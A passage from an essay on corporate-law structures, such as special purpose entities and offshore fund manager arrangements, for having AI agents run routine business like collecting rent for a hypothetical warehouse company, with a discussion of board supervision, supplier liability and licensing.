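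The objection seems right about a whole business run by one agent, but splitting is a good answer for the routine parts. A company could let AI agents collect its rent under SPE-style limits, though those limits would not make an agent a trustworthy landlord.

### Keeping the manager outside the company

Offshore SPEs offer another way for an entity to use outside judgment. The Cayman Islands lawyer Ta (2025), in *Fintech 2025*, compares AI-run entities with the islands' investment funds and structured finance deals. In these arrangements, an SPE commonly hires a regulated investment manager to choose and carry out investments. The SPE's directors approve the strategy and supervise the manager, and regulators can require licences and regular reports.

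For Dock Road, this would mean keeping the narrow company and its human board, and hiring the AI agent under a contract that sets out which leases it could sign and when the board could replace it. This seems a better starting point than the AIC, which has no board and makes the agent the company's manager. The bank could also replace a bad agent more easily, because the company and its loan could continue unchanged.

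Ta points out that the comparison fails in three ways. An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it directly accountable as they could hold an investment manager. It acts autonomously, so it needs a framework for human oversight, and it has no licence that could be revoked. He suggests that regulators may need technology teams able to examine and stress-test an agent's code.

Lack of legal personality may be the easiest of these to deal with. Dock Road could sign its contract with the agent's supplier, which could promise to pay for certain losses. A government could also license such suppliers, much as it licenses investment managers. The supplier would then have money and a reputation at stake, even though its software had neither. Some suppliers would refuse to accept that risk, and the bank could learn something useful from their refusal.

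Supervision is harder. Brensing summarizes work by Noam Kolt, who argues that the usual ways of governing an agent fail when it acts faster than people can and makes decisions they can't interpret. A board that meets every three months could review a few dozen leases, but it would need software to review thousands of trades, and it would have to trust that software.

Human managers create a weaker version of the same problem, as mortgage servicers did. The servicers' contracts covered the cost of foreclosing but not of helping borrowers, and replacing the servicers with AI agents wouldn't have fixed that.

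The board could probably limit an agent that runs a single warehouse. It might cap total rent cuts, have a person approve every lease, and let the agent handle small repairs on its own. The directors would have to do more than Kingston Square's directors, who held no meetings for years.
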